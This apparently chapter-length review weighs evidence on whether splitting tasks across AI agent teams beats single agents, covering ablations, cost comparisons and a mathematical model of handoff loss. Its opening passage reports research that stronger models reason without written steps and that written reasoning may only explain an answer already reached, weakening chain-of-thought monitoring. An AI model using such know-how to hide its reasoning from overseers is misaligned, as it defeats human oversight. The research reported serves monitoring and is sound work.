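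Stronger models can also do more without writing anything down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2026, summarises a technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. The researchers gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out any working. According to a Chinese news article about the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a student who is good at competition mathematics about 40 minutes. The earlier models that AISI had tested could solve problems that would take about six minutes at most. These times are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, and don't describe what the model does.

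OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) connects the ability to reason without written steps to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Models that predict text better are also better at this kind of reasoning, and some changes to a model's design help as well. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) mentions a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that passes its data through the same layers several times before it produces a token.

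A capable model seems to do in one go what a weaker model has to do in steps, but this doesn't necessarily support the holistic-learning objection. A model that writes no steps may still carry them out internally, as Huang and colleagues' small networks did. If GPT-6 Astra does loop, it has more opportunity to calculate one thing after another before it writes anything. Or the model may combine many steps at once, as Tsilivis and colleagues' networks seemed to do. A test score can't distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers would have to look inside the model, or alter one part of the calculation and see whether the rest changes.

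A written chain of thought does not prove that the model needed its steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimated, at each step of a response, how likely the model was to reach the right answer from there. In the smallest models, 25% of responses had a high chance of success from the first step to the last, compared with 39% in the largest. Larger models did better mainly because they had effectively solved more of the problems before they began to write, rather than because they recovered more often from a bad start. Someone who reads a response that was likely to succeed from the start may be checking an explanation of an answer the model had already reached.

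## Do AI agents do better when a task is split up?

In most of those experiments, a model could write its answer in a single context. Agents do longer jobs, such as building a website, and a lead agent can hand each part of the job to a subagent. Researchers test whether this helps by comparing a team of agents with one agent that does the whole job, but the two usually differ in more than whether the job is split.

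Suppose the checkout page of an online shop has stopped working. If one agent repairs the database while another repairs the page, they have divided the task. If four agents each try to repair everything and the developer keeps the best result, any benefit comes from the extra attempts, not from dividing the task. If one agent does the repair and another tests it, the benefit may come from the testing. All three arrangements also tend to use more computation than a single agent, which might have done just as well given more time.

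Extra attempts can improve results a great deal by themselves. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and *k* agents work independently, then:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 40% of the time has an 87% chance of at least one success in four attempts. The developer benefits only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. The real chance is also likely to be lower, because agents running the same model tend to make the same mistakes, as Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) point out in *The New Science of Managing Agents*.

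### Teams that don't divide the task

In 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent has subagents research different parts of a question at the same time. It beat a single agent by 90.2% on the company's own test. But Anthropic found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, and that multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The subagents may have helped mainly by letting the system read more. That is still a benefit of dividing the work if one context could not have held all the reading, but these results don't show that the division improved the reasoning.

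Stanford University researchers compared single agents with teams given the same amount of computation. According to The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, they concluded that teams seem better largely because they use more computation, with important exceptions.

*Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Zou, 2026) describes one such exception. Teams answered questions from five mathematics and physics tests, using strategies for working together that they had learned on a few dozen other problems. Working alone, the strongest member of each team answered an average of 48.8% of the questions correctly. That rose to 58.7% when it was given as much computation as the whole team. The team got 66.7%. So extra computation accounts for about ten points of the team's 18-point gain, and working together accounts for the other eight.

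The team also beat the 59.0% it would have scored by picking a correct answer whenever at least one member, working separately, had found one. The members must therefore have been correcting and combining one another's reasoning. They could take on different roles, but nobody divided the questions for them in advance, so this is evidence for discussion rather than decomposition.

In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave their agents no roles, only a shared folder for notes and files. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar problems, these teams did as well as four times as many agents working separately. In another task, the agents had to write the smallest possible program for recognising handwritten digits. Four communicating agents produced a program of 1,957 bytes, while the best of four independent agents reached 3,160 bytes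 and the best human solution was 2,461. Park and colleagues add that independent agents may do better when computation is limited or when there is no clear measure of progress.

One agent can get some of these benefits by starting afresh. *Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) describes agents that worked for up to several days on research and engineering problems and tended to get stuck on one kind of idea. The remedy was to copy the agent at intervals. Each copy kept the files but started with an empty context, and after a while only the best copy continued. Across 13 tasks, this scored 44.4% higher than using the same amount of computation to run the agent several times and keep the best result. Each copy worked on the whole problem, so a fresh context can help even when the task isn't split up.

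### Removing only the division

Researchers can isolate the effect of dividing a task by building a team of agents, then removing the division and keeping everything else the same. The company Minitap did this with a system that operates Android phones. Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026) tested the system in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* using AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks in 20 apps, such as calendars and maps. When the agents finish, a program checks the phone's state to see whether they succeeded.

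The system has five agents. One breaks the goal into subgoals, another tracks which are complete, and a third captures what is on the phone. The fourth decides what to do next, and the fifth turns the decision into instructions for ordinary software. Favreau and colleagues removed one feature at a time and ran each version twice on 90 of the tasks.

| Version | Tasks completed | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
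|---|---|---|
| Full system | 79.4% | |
| No final check against the goal | 76.1% | −3.3 (−10.6 to +3.3) |
| No automatic check of typed text | 78.9% | −0.6 (−7.2 to +6.7) |
| No detector for repeated actions | 80.0% | +0.6 (−5.0 to +6.1) |
| One agent, with the other features | 53.3% | −26.1 (−35.6 to −16.7) |
| One agent, without the other features | 41.7% | −37.8 (−47.8 to −27.8) |

Replacing the five agents with one lowered performance by 26 points, while no single check made a reliable difference. This is some of the best evidence for dividing an agent's work. The comparison is imperfect because the detector for repeated actions did not operate in the one-agent version. Removing the detector did not hurt the full system, but a single agent may need it more. In the version without the other features, 20 of the 105 failures came from repeating an action that didn't work. Those 20 were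 about 11% of all attempts, so even a perfect detector would probably not have recovered all 26 points.

The difference in computation is a more serious problem. All versions had the same limits of 30 minutes and 400 steps, but the full system typically took 281 seconds per task, while the single agent without the other features took 137. Five agents also make more calls to a model than one. Some of the 26-point difference may come from this extra computation rather than from splitting up the task.

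It is also unclear why the division helped. Minitap's developers had expected a single agent to get confused when plans and records of past actions accumulated in the same context. When Favreau and colleagues classified the single agent's failures, they found none of that kind. Only 12 of the 105 failures involved any problem managing context, such as losing track of completed steps. The largest group, 31 failures, involved misreading the screen or choosing the wrong place on it, and this version of the agent had no screenshots.

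The division did let Minitap use cheap models for most roles. When only the deciding agent had a strong model, the system still completed 79.4% of the tasks, at $1.12 each instead of $1.26. With a cheap model in that role too, it completed 10%. Minitap later improved the system until it averaged 98.0% on new versions of all 116 tasks, but did not retest it without the division. Its developers had also designed the software around five agents, and a single agent might have done better if they had spent as long designing for one.

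### Dividing a task to fit the tools

*TaReD* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gain, of up to 40 percentage points, but most of it probably did not come from dividing the task. The study used AppWorld, a simulated set of nine apps with 457 tools in total. An agent that reads every tool's description fills its context with information it doesn't need, and one that receives a shortlist may lack a tool it needs later.

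TaReD arranges the tools in a tree. Shopping, for example, might have branches for the catalogue, the cart and orders, with the tools for searching or paying under those. The agent explores the relevant branches and divides the task into stages that the tools can carry out. If a stage is still too complicated, the agent explores further and divides it again. Each stage receives only the earlier results it depends on, and the agent looks up a tool's exact instructions just before using it.

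Mao and colleagues compared TaReD with three existing methods on difficult AppWorld tasks, using the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and the same limits on time and steps. They also tested TaReD's task-splitting method without the tree.

| How the agent works | How it finds tools | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Plans everything, then follows the plan | Shortlist | 29.3% |
| Divides the task when a direct attempt fails | Shortlist | 46.7% |
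| Works straight through, one action at a time | Shortlist | 51.3% |
| Divides the task repeatedly (TaReD's method) | Shortlist | 51.3% |
| Divides the task repeatedly | All 457 descriptions | 52.0% |
| Divides the task repeatedly | Shortlist it can add to | 58.7% |
| Divides the task repeatedly | Tree | 69.3% |

TaReD's 40-point gain was over the agent that planned everything in advance, which is also a way of dividing a task. The agent that worked straight through is a better comparison, and TaReD beat it by 18 points. But when both had only a shortlist, they completed the same share of tasks, so dividing the task helped only in combination with a better way of finding tools.

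Nobody gave the tree to the agent that worked straight through, so we can't tell whether the tree showed TaReD where to divide the task, as Mao and colleagues believe, or just let it find tools that the shortlist left out. Missing tools were part of the problem. There was strong evidence that the shortlist lacked an essential tool in 12% of the tasks, and those tasks made up about a quarter of the failures.

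Splitting up the task may also have made the agent more consistent. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios, each with several versions of the same job. With a shortlist, TaReD's method succeeded on every version in 32% of the scenarios, compared with 26% for the agent that did not split up the task.

The worst result in the table came from fixing all the steps before starting. A plan made that early, like Taatgen's instructions for making tea, can't account for what the agent discovers on the way. Both agents that could divide the task as they went did much better, so when a task is divided seems to matter as well as how.

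### Six teams against one agent

The results are less favourable to teams on shorter problems. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent on 3,302 questions from ten tests in mathematics, reading, programming and following instructions. All of them used GPT-4.1, and each system answered every question three times. Each system also ran once on GAIA, a set of 165 longer tasks that involve searching for information, inspecting files and using other tools.

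| System | Correct on the ten tests | Tokens per question on the ten tests | Correct on GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7% | 23,700 | 37.6% |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 30,000 | 36.4% |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 103,000 | 38.2% |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 33,000 | 37.0% |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 8,700 | 46.7% |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 7,700 | 39.4% |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 11,600 | 35.8% |

On the ten tests, five of the six systems did worse than the single agent, by 1.7 to 8.8 percentage points. But not all of these systems divide tasks. In LLM-Debate, agents argue about complete answers, and EvoAgent evolves the agents' prompts. Fu and colleagues set the same step limit for each run of the single agent, but a team could start many such runs, so the amount of computation also varied.

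Jarvis comes closest to decomposition. A controller plans the task, hands the parts to others, and writes a response from what they return. On the ten tests, Jarvis scored seven points lower than the single agent but used about a third as many tokens, so either dividing the task or doing less work could explain the lower score. On GAIA, it completed 77 tasks to the single agent's 62 while using 28% fewer tokens, so more computation can't explain the improvement. GAIA is the better result for decomposition, though it is a single run. With another model, Qwen3-32B, Jarvis completed fewer tasks than the single agent (26.1% compared with 30.9%).

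Correct answers can get lost when agents pass them to each other. On 371 school mathematics problems, Fu and colleagues compared the first answer from one of ChatEval's agents with the team's final answer. The answer changed from correct to wrong in 36 cases and from wrong to correct in only six. In one example, agents gave the correct answer in their own responses, but the final output didn't include it. Yet ChatEval raised the score on a test of following detailed instructions from 63.1% to 85.3%, the largest gain by any system on any of the ten tests, which a developer would miss by looking only at the average.

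The best GAIA result came from a workflow in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that created agents during each task. Running GPT-4.1, it completed 110 of the 165 tasks, or 66.7%. It completed 18 of the 26 hardest tasks, compared with five for the single agent, and recorded about a ninth as many tokens per task. However, its software and limits differed from those of the other systems, so Fu and colleagues do not attribute its success to the way it divided the work.

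*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) controlled the budget more closely by giving single agents and teams the same maximum number of rounds in total, so each member of a team had fewer rounds than an agent working alone. On a test of financial analysis, every type of team scored 57% to 81% higher than the single agent. On SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix faults in real software, every type of team scored 2% to 15% lower. Extra rounds can't explain the gain in finance, but the experiment did not separate the effect of dividing the task from the effect of discussing it.

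A higher score may also show only that a team finishes more often. On the 492 test questions in *ST-Bench*, a set of scientific data-analysis problems, GPT-5 alone scored 11.0 out of 100. *ST-Bench* (2026) reports that nine of ten automatically designed teams beat that score, and the best scored 32.0. The teams gained mainly by producing usable numbers for more of the questions. Where there were usable numbers, the strongest teams met the targets about as often as GPT-5 alone. GPT-5 also had only one turn, so the teams had more chances to notice a mistake and try again.

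Even if a team's steps are useful, they may not require separate agents. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues (2026) had one model, GPT-4o mini, go through the steps of a multi-agent workflow by itself. With the best workflow, it scored higher on all six tests than when it answered directly, for example 81.4% compared with 72.6% on short programming problems and 93.3% compared with 87.0% on school mathematics. Workflows can include checks and repeated attempts as well as subtasks, so this doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the problem. But it does mean that a developer can try dividing a task without the drawbacks of hand-offs between agents.

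### Building web applications

Most of these questions take a person minutes. Software projects take longer and have more obvious parts, so they should suit a team better. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested this with 50 web applications, each needing a database, an interface and the code connecting them. An agent built each application from a written specification, and other agents then tested it by clicking through it. The score is the share of these tests that passed.

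Vals AI used two models, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each at medium and maximum reasoning settings. In a team, the lead agent could use up to five subagents at once. This table shows the single agent's figure before the arrow and the team's figure after it.

| Model and setting | Score | Average cost per application | Median time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% → 84.9% | $1.22 → $3.07 | 12.4 → 11.9 |
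| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% → 90.4% | $4.82 → $8.54 | 38.4 → 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% → 91.2% | $4.08 → $9.10 | 20.3 → 26.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% → 93.2% | $23.77 → $122 | 74.7 → 174.1 |

Teams cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much, and only Sol at the medium setting improved reliably, by 7.3 points. That result is unlikely to be due to chance, even after accounting for the four comparisons Vals AI made. The other three differences could easily be due to chance, but a modest benefit is also possible, since the 95% interval for Opus at the maximum setting runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 8.3.

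Even the reliable improvement may not come from dividing the work. Vals AI told each lead agent to split the job into independent parts, delegate them, then combine and verify the results, so the teams also had more computation and an explicit instruction to check their work. Sol gained more from a higher reasoning setting than from a team. Working alone at the maximum setting, it scored 89.0%, though it cost 1.6 times as much as the team at the medium setting and took three times as long. The team may therefore be preferable when time is short, but a single Opus at the medium setting scored about as well as Sol's best team for less than half the price.

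Most of the extra cost came from reading the same text repeatedly. Each subagent's context holds the specification and a record of its work, and the software resends all of it to the model at each call. With Opus at the maximum setting, the subagents read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, compared with 55 million for the single agent.

The two models also divided the work differently. Sol gave parts of the application to several subagents within the first few minutes and tested the result itself. Working in parallel, as Simon's watchmaker Hora could if he hired assistants, cut Sol's time by more than a quarter at the maximum setting. Opus usually began by writing down how the parts would fit together, then used subagents to build and test them in successive rounds. The initial plan should help prevent mismatches between the parts, but each round had to wait for the one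 before, so the team took longer than a single agent.

The results suggest that a developer should try a higher reasoning setting or another model before paying for a team. But Vals AI ran each of the eight arrangements only once, on a single type of software, so the results don't show that teams are useless for programming.

### Hard mathematics

Lattimer and colleagues report much larger gains on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a collection of research-level mathematics. Agents running GPT-6.1 Sol solved 35% of them when working independently, 57% as a team of four, and 78% in what the researchers call a phased organisation. These percentages represent only about eight, 13 and 18 problems, so a few lucky solutions would change them considerably.

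Agents that share their ideas in a team tend to settle too early on the same one. Lattimer and colleagues designed their system around this weakness, drawing on research about groupthink in human organisations. The system first explores alternative lines of reasoning, then has a team check each promising answer.

The team of four gained 22 points and the phased organisation added another 21, for a total of 43. None of this gain is clear evidence for decomposition, since agents can explore alternatives and check answers without splitting a proof into smaller proofs. The phased organisation added both exploring and checking, so the three percentages don't show how much each contributed to the last 21 points. In a different test, ProgramLab, the same ten agents worked either as one group or as separate teams. The better structure gained up to 13 points, but which one was better depended on the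 task.

A long proof can still be a good task to split up. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe how 1,000 agents at Anthropic, working with a shared database, reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, one that a computer can check step by step. Dozens of agents running an earlier model had produced the first complete version in September. Formal proofs suit a team because software can check each intermediate result separately, like the dials on Simon's defective safe. The result shows that agents can now combine a very large number of pieces into a correct whole, though not that one agent would have failed with the same amount of computation.

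### What developers advise

Graham Neubig, who helped build OpenHands, a set of tools for building programming agents, argues that developers often add agents too readily. His example in *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems* is a team for fixing software, with separate agents to plan the work, reproduce the fault, find the files responsible, edit them and verify the repair. The verifier might need to search the files to confirm that the repair is complete, but only another agent has the search tools. The agent that finds the files might pass on only a summary that leaves out something the editor needs. Developers also have to maintain separate instructions or code for each agent.

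Neubig instead proposes one agent that has general tools for writing code, running it and browsing the web, and that gets all its instructions in a single prompt. He concedes that a long prompt costs more and can distract the model. He also accepts that specialised agents work well when a task matches their roles, and that separate agents are the right choice when one of them has access to confidential information or when they act for different people. He argues from experience and doesn't test his claims in a controlled comparison.

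OpenHands has also published an argument for the opposite view. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng (2026) argues that single agents struggle with accuracy and speed when a job has dozens of interdependent subtasks, such as writing a whole programming library or reproducing a research paper. Geng's system, CAID, borrows the methods of human programmers by having agents work on separate copies of the code, then merge and test their changes. The separate copies keep one agent's unfinished work from interfering with another's, and the tests can reveal parts that don't fit together.

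Anthropic sells models for both kinds of system, and in October 2026 it published *Building agents*, which advises on when to use fewer subagents. According to *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026), many companies build agents that mirror their departments, with one for invoices, another for shipping and a third for returns. The agents lose details in hand-offs, and their jobs overlap. Departments write conflicting instructions, and each improves its own agent while nobody measures the overall result. Anthropic recommends a single agent that loads instructions and tools only when it needs them.

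One customer reported that this was about twice as fast as its previous team of agents. Anthropic doesn't name the customer, and a company that merges its agents will probably also clean up years of contradictory instructions, which could improve the results even if the number of agents stayed the same. TaReD's agent also found tools only as it needed them, so this part of the advice has some experimental support whether or not a developer divides the task.

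The advice doesn't rule out subagents. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives the example of adding a feature to a large project. While writing the feature, the main agent may need to know how another part of the software handles logins, or whether a function for formatting dates already exists. A subagent can read through the files to find out without knowing much about the new feature, and the main agent's context doesn't fill up with everything the subagent read. The main agent still writes the whole feature.

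## What decides whether splitting helps, and do stronger agents need it less?

Using a subagent keeps the main agent's context short, but the hand-off introduces losses. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models this trade-off mathematically. In the model, each further step becomes less reliable as the context grows, and every hand-off loses some information. Dividing a task helps only if it prevents more loss from long context than it adds through hand-offs.

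They measure loss in a way that lets them add it up from step to step. If a step fails with probability ε, its loss is −log(1 − ε), where log is the natural logarithm. A step that fails 1% of the time has a loss of about 0.01, and one that fails half the time has a loss of about 0.69. The chance that the whole task succeeds is then:

P(success) = e^(−total loss)

The example below uses invented figures, not Anchan and Sen's. Suppose a task has 40 steps. The first step in any context loses 0.001, the second loses 0.002, and so on. A better agent loses a tenth as much at each step.

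| Agent and arrangement | Loss from steps | Loss from hand-offs | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One context | 0.82 | 0 | 44% |
| Four contexts, 0.05 per hand-off | 0.22 | 0.15 | 69% |
| Four contexts, 0.25 per hand-off | 0.22 | 0.75 | 38% |
| Two contexts, 0.25 per hand-off | 0.42 | 0.25 | 51% |
| Better agent, one context | 0.082 | 0 | 92% |
| Better agent, four contexts, 0.05 per hand-off | 0.022 | 0.15 | 84% |

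Splitting a task across four contexts works better than using one when hand-offs add little overhead, but worse when they add a lot. Even with high overhead, two contexts still work better than one. The stronger agent does best when the task is not split.

That last result assumes that the better agent loses as much at each hand-off as before. If it also wrote better notes and its hand-off loss fell tenfold, four contexts would again do better than one, with a success rate of 96% rather than 92%. People might also give it longer tasks. With hand-off loss still at 0.05, it would complete a 200-step task 13% of the time in one context and 54% of the time in five contexts of 40 steps. So even if better agents no longer need today's tasks divided, they may still benefit from dividing the longer tasks that people give them next.

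### When division starts to win

Anchan and Sen's theorems use these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L | Number of steps in the task |
| m | Number of steps each agent does before handing over |
| c₀ | Length of the instructions, in tokens |
| k | Tokens that each step adds to the context |
| s | Length of the note that one agent writes for the next |
| g(c) | Loss on a step when the context holds c tokens |
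| h | Loss from one hand-off |

The theorems rest on four assumptions:

- Steps fail independently of one another, given the length of the context and the amount of thinking, and the task succeeds only if every step does.
- Adding text to the context never makes a step more reliable.
- A single agent keeps its whole history, while each new agent starts with the instructions and a note.
- A note has no advantage over the full history except that it is shorter, and every hand-off loses the same amount.

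The first assumption is the least realistic for programming, where an agent can go back and repair an early mistake after a test fails.

Suppose a new agent does every step, so m is 1. At step t, a single agent's context would hold c₀ + kt tokens, but a fresh agent's context holds only c₀ + s + k. The extra loss from staying in the old context is:

aₜ = g(c₀ + kt) − g(c₀ + s + k)

The total advantage of dividing the task, D(L), is the extra loss avoided from the second step onwards, minus the cost of the hand-offs:

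D(L) = (a₂ + a₃ + … + a_L) − (L − 1)h

As t increases, aₜ never falls. Let a∞ be its limit, which may be infinite. The first theorem is that if a∞ is greater than h, division starts to help at some length L* and helps on every longer task. If a∞ is no greater than h, division into single steps never helps. This is because each extra step in the task changes the advantage of division by the next value of aₜ minus h. That difference never falls, so once the advantage begins to grow, it keeps growing.

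Larger pieces can win where single steps can't, because each hand-off then saves context loss over several steps. The second theorem covers the case in which g(c) levels off at some maximum, g_max. It adds up all the loss that a fresh agent could avoid if it kept working indefinitely:

A∞ = [g_max − g(c₀ + s + k)] + [g_max − g(c₀ + s + 2k)] + …

If A∞ is greater than h, some piece size wins on all sufficiently long tasks. Otherwise, none does. In one of Anchan and Sen's numerical checks, a∞ was 0.163, h was 0.204 and A∞ was 1.71. One-step pieces never won, but five-step pieces first won on a nine-step task. If g(c) rises without limit, every piece size wins once the task is long enough.

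The other two theorems on division assume that loss rises in a straight line, g(c) = g₀ + λc, where g₀ is the loss with an empty context and λ is the extra loss per token. The length at which single steps start to win is then the first whole number, from 2 upwards, that is greater than 2(h + λs)/(λk). For long tasks, the best number of steps per agent is about:

m* = √(2h / (λk))

If the hand-off penalty quadruples, each agent should therefore do about twice as many steps. In the invented example, where λk was 0.001 and h was 0.05, each agent should do ten steps, and the better agent should do about 32.

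Anchan and Sen use the model to explain why other theorists have proved apparently opposite results. Tran and Kiela showed that one agent does at least as well as a team on the same budget, but they assumed that the agent makes perfect use of its context, however long. If g(c) never rises, the model gives the same result. Tang and colleagues proved that a team's advantage grows with the length of the task. But they let the team make several attempts at every step without counting the extra ones against its budget, so their theorem is about the benefit of extra attempts, and we can conclude little from it about dividing work.

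### Testing the model on ledgers

Anchan and Sen tested the model by having gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, keep the running balance of a ledger. Some transactions referred to earlier ones only by number, such as the reversal of a deposit made up to twelve transactions before. Either one agent worked through the whole ledger, or a series of agents each handled five transactions and passed a note to the next.

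As the context grew from under 2,000 tokens to over 36,000, the single agent's failure rate per transaction rose from 2.7% to 71%. From these failure rates and a separate measurement of hand-off loss, the researchers calculated that splitting the task should start to beat using a single agent at about ten transactions. They then compared their predictions with results on 100 ledgers of each length. The table leaves out percentage fees because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong.

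| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Divided, predicted | Divided, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

Splitting the task also produced more correct final balances at every ledger length, with 64% correct compared with 49% on the shortest ledgers. Extra computation is unlikely to explain this, because on the longest ledgers both arrangements wrote about the same number of tokens and the single agent read ten times as many.

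The predictions are very close, but the test is easier than it looks. Anchan and Sen settled the details of their analysis only after all the runs had finished. All three lengths were past the predicted crossover, so they never tested whether a single agent does better on a ledger of five transactions. Their estimate of the hand-off loss was 0.036, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.18, so hand-offs may not have hurt performance. The notes were also unusually good, because each agent had instructions to record the balance, every open hold and the last twelve transactions, which covered what later agents might need. In most projects, nobody can write such a list in advance.

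How much a long context hurts also depends on what counts as a failure. In another experiment with the same model, the researchers put irrelevant text before arithmetic problems. The model got 5.5% of the answers wrong with almost no extra text and 6% wrong with about 63,000 tokens. But the share of responses that left out the required answer line rose from zero to 25.5%, though the number in those responses was usually right. Repeating the instruction next to the question might fix this omission more easily than dividing the work.

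### Tasks that suit a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* covers 260 combinations of models, tests and ways of organising agents. The types of team that beat single agents at financial analysis did 39% to 70% worse than single agents on Plancraft, a test based on Minecraft, even though the researchers had scored the two tests as almost equally complex (0.41 and 0.42). They argue that this is because a team can look into a company's filings, news and operations separately, whereas each move in Plancraft depends on the one before. This is close to Naylor and Briggs's idea that the organisation of a task matters as well as its complexity.

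In one Plancraft task, a single agent making a stone wall looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, a second to check which materials were available, and a third to craft the wall. Finding the recipe took one search and every agent could already see the materials, so only the third job was necessary. Messages between the agents also used up part of the team's budget.

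The transactions in Anchan and Sen's ledgers also depended on earlier ones, yet division helped there, probably because the task was longer. A three-step task causes so little context loss that even a hand-off with little overhead is a waste. Dependence between steps increases that overhead, but splitting a long enough task can still be worthwhile.

### Do stronger models gain less?

The same study suggests that adding agents tends to make results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This fits the results on repairing software, where single agents averaged 52% and teams did slightly worse. But on a test of office tasks, single agents averaged 63%, and one type of team still improved on that by 6%. On a test of command-line work, single agents averaged only 34%, and no type of team improved on that by more than 2%.

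The 45% figure is also less exact than it sounds. The researchers got it by dividing one estimated coefficient by another, and the 95% interval for the first (−0.07 to 0.16) includes zero. Their full formula accounts for about 37% of the variation in held-back test results, but a much simpler one that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents accounts for 36%. The full formula correctly identified the best arrangement in 87% of the held-back cases, so it may be more useful for choosing an arrangement than for predicting a score. A success rate above 45% can also mean that the task is easy, so the rule doesn't isolate the effect of a stronger model.

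*Decompose, Don't Expand* (Gowda, 2026) gives a more direct comparison. Nine models edited 3D scenes in response to 88 plain-language requests. At first, each model had to identify the object, the operation and any values, such as a distance. Gowda then split the task by having ordinary software identify the object and operation whenever the request was unambiguous. The five smallest models are versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with sizes given in billions of weights. Each table cell shows the score before and after the split.

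| Model | All requests | Choosing the object | Choosing the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 27% → 85% | 5% → 91% | 9% → 86% |
| 1.5 billion | 71% → 88% | 55% → 91% | 76% → 86% |
| 3 billion | 64% → 86% | 36% → 91% | 77% → 86% |
| 7 billion | 72% → 88% | 41% → 91% | 95% → 86% |
| 14 billion | 77% → 89% | 45% → 91% | 95% → 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83% → 86% | 59% → 86% | 95% → 86% |
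| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84% → 89% | 59% → 91% | 100% → 86% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81% → 89% | 50% → 91% | 95% → 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 89% → 90% | 68% → 91% | 100% → 86% |

The smallest model gained 58 points, while Claude Fable gained one. The six strongest models chose the operation better by themselves than with the software (last column), which gives some support to the holistic-learning objection. The software applied a fixed rule, so weak and strong models alike ended up at the rule's level. But Fable gained 23 points on choosing the object, so a strong model can benefit from handing over the right part.

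Gowda tested one kind of task and ran most of the Claude conditions once. Each figure in the last two columns is based on only 22 requests. Gowda also divided the work between a model and ordinary software, not between agents. The software worked only because people had already labelled the objects. The model had to name any unlabelled parts, and scores for that still ranged from 67% for the smallest model to 100% for Opus and Fable.

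Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EFFGEN*, found the opposite trend when a model divided its own work. They built a system for running small models as agents and tested it on 13 sets of questions. Removing its ability to split complex questions into subtasks lowered the average score by 3.3 points for a model with 1.5 billion weights, 4.7 points for one with 7 billion and 5.5 points for one with 32 billion. The full system still helped small models most, beating the best alternative by 13.2 points at the smallest size and 6.0 at the largest, mainly because small models gained more from shorter and clearer prompts. All of these models are weak by current standards, so the benefit of splitting may not keep growing in the strongest ones.

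Dividing a task well may not help if an agent can't do the parts. *LAGO* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system whose lead agent divides a task, gives the parts to other agents and checks their results. The lead can also reuse agents that worked on earlier tasks. The table shows results on 50 difficult programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 100 BrowseComp questions.

| Lead agent | Agent doing the parts | Programming | Web search |
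|---|---|---|---|
| None | DeepSeek-V3.2, doing the whole task | 34% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50% | 46% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained to divide tasks | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40% | 32% |
| Qwen3-30B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 34% | 32% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained to divide tasks | Qwen3-30B | 6% | 6% |
| Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-30B | 4% | 5% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 gained a lot from splitting when it also divided the tasks as lead, but little or nothing when Qwen3-30B was the lead. Training Qwen3-30B to divide tasks barely helped when it also had to do the subtasks. Wu and colleagues did not pair the strongest lead with the weaker workers or test Qwen3-30B working alone, so we can't tell how much a very good division would have helped Qwen3-30B.

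More detailed instructions could also do harm. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the worker, the trained lead solved five programming tasks that the untrained one had failed, but failed two that the untrained one had solved. Wu and colleagues attribute those two failures to subtasks specified so narrowly that the worker missed unusual cases a broader instruction would have covered. In a separate test with a newer model, removing the division into subtasks lowered the number of tasks solved from 30 to 26 out of 50, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

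### A million steps without an error

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle is the strongest counterexample to the idea that splitting a task only adds complexity. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can't go on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). In earlier tests, leading models working alone usually succeeded with five or six disks but failed with more.

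*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the 20-disk puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning. For every move, several new agents answer separately until one answer is three votes ahead of any other. Each agent sees the overall strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new positions.

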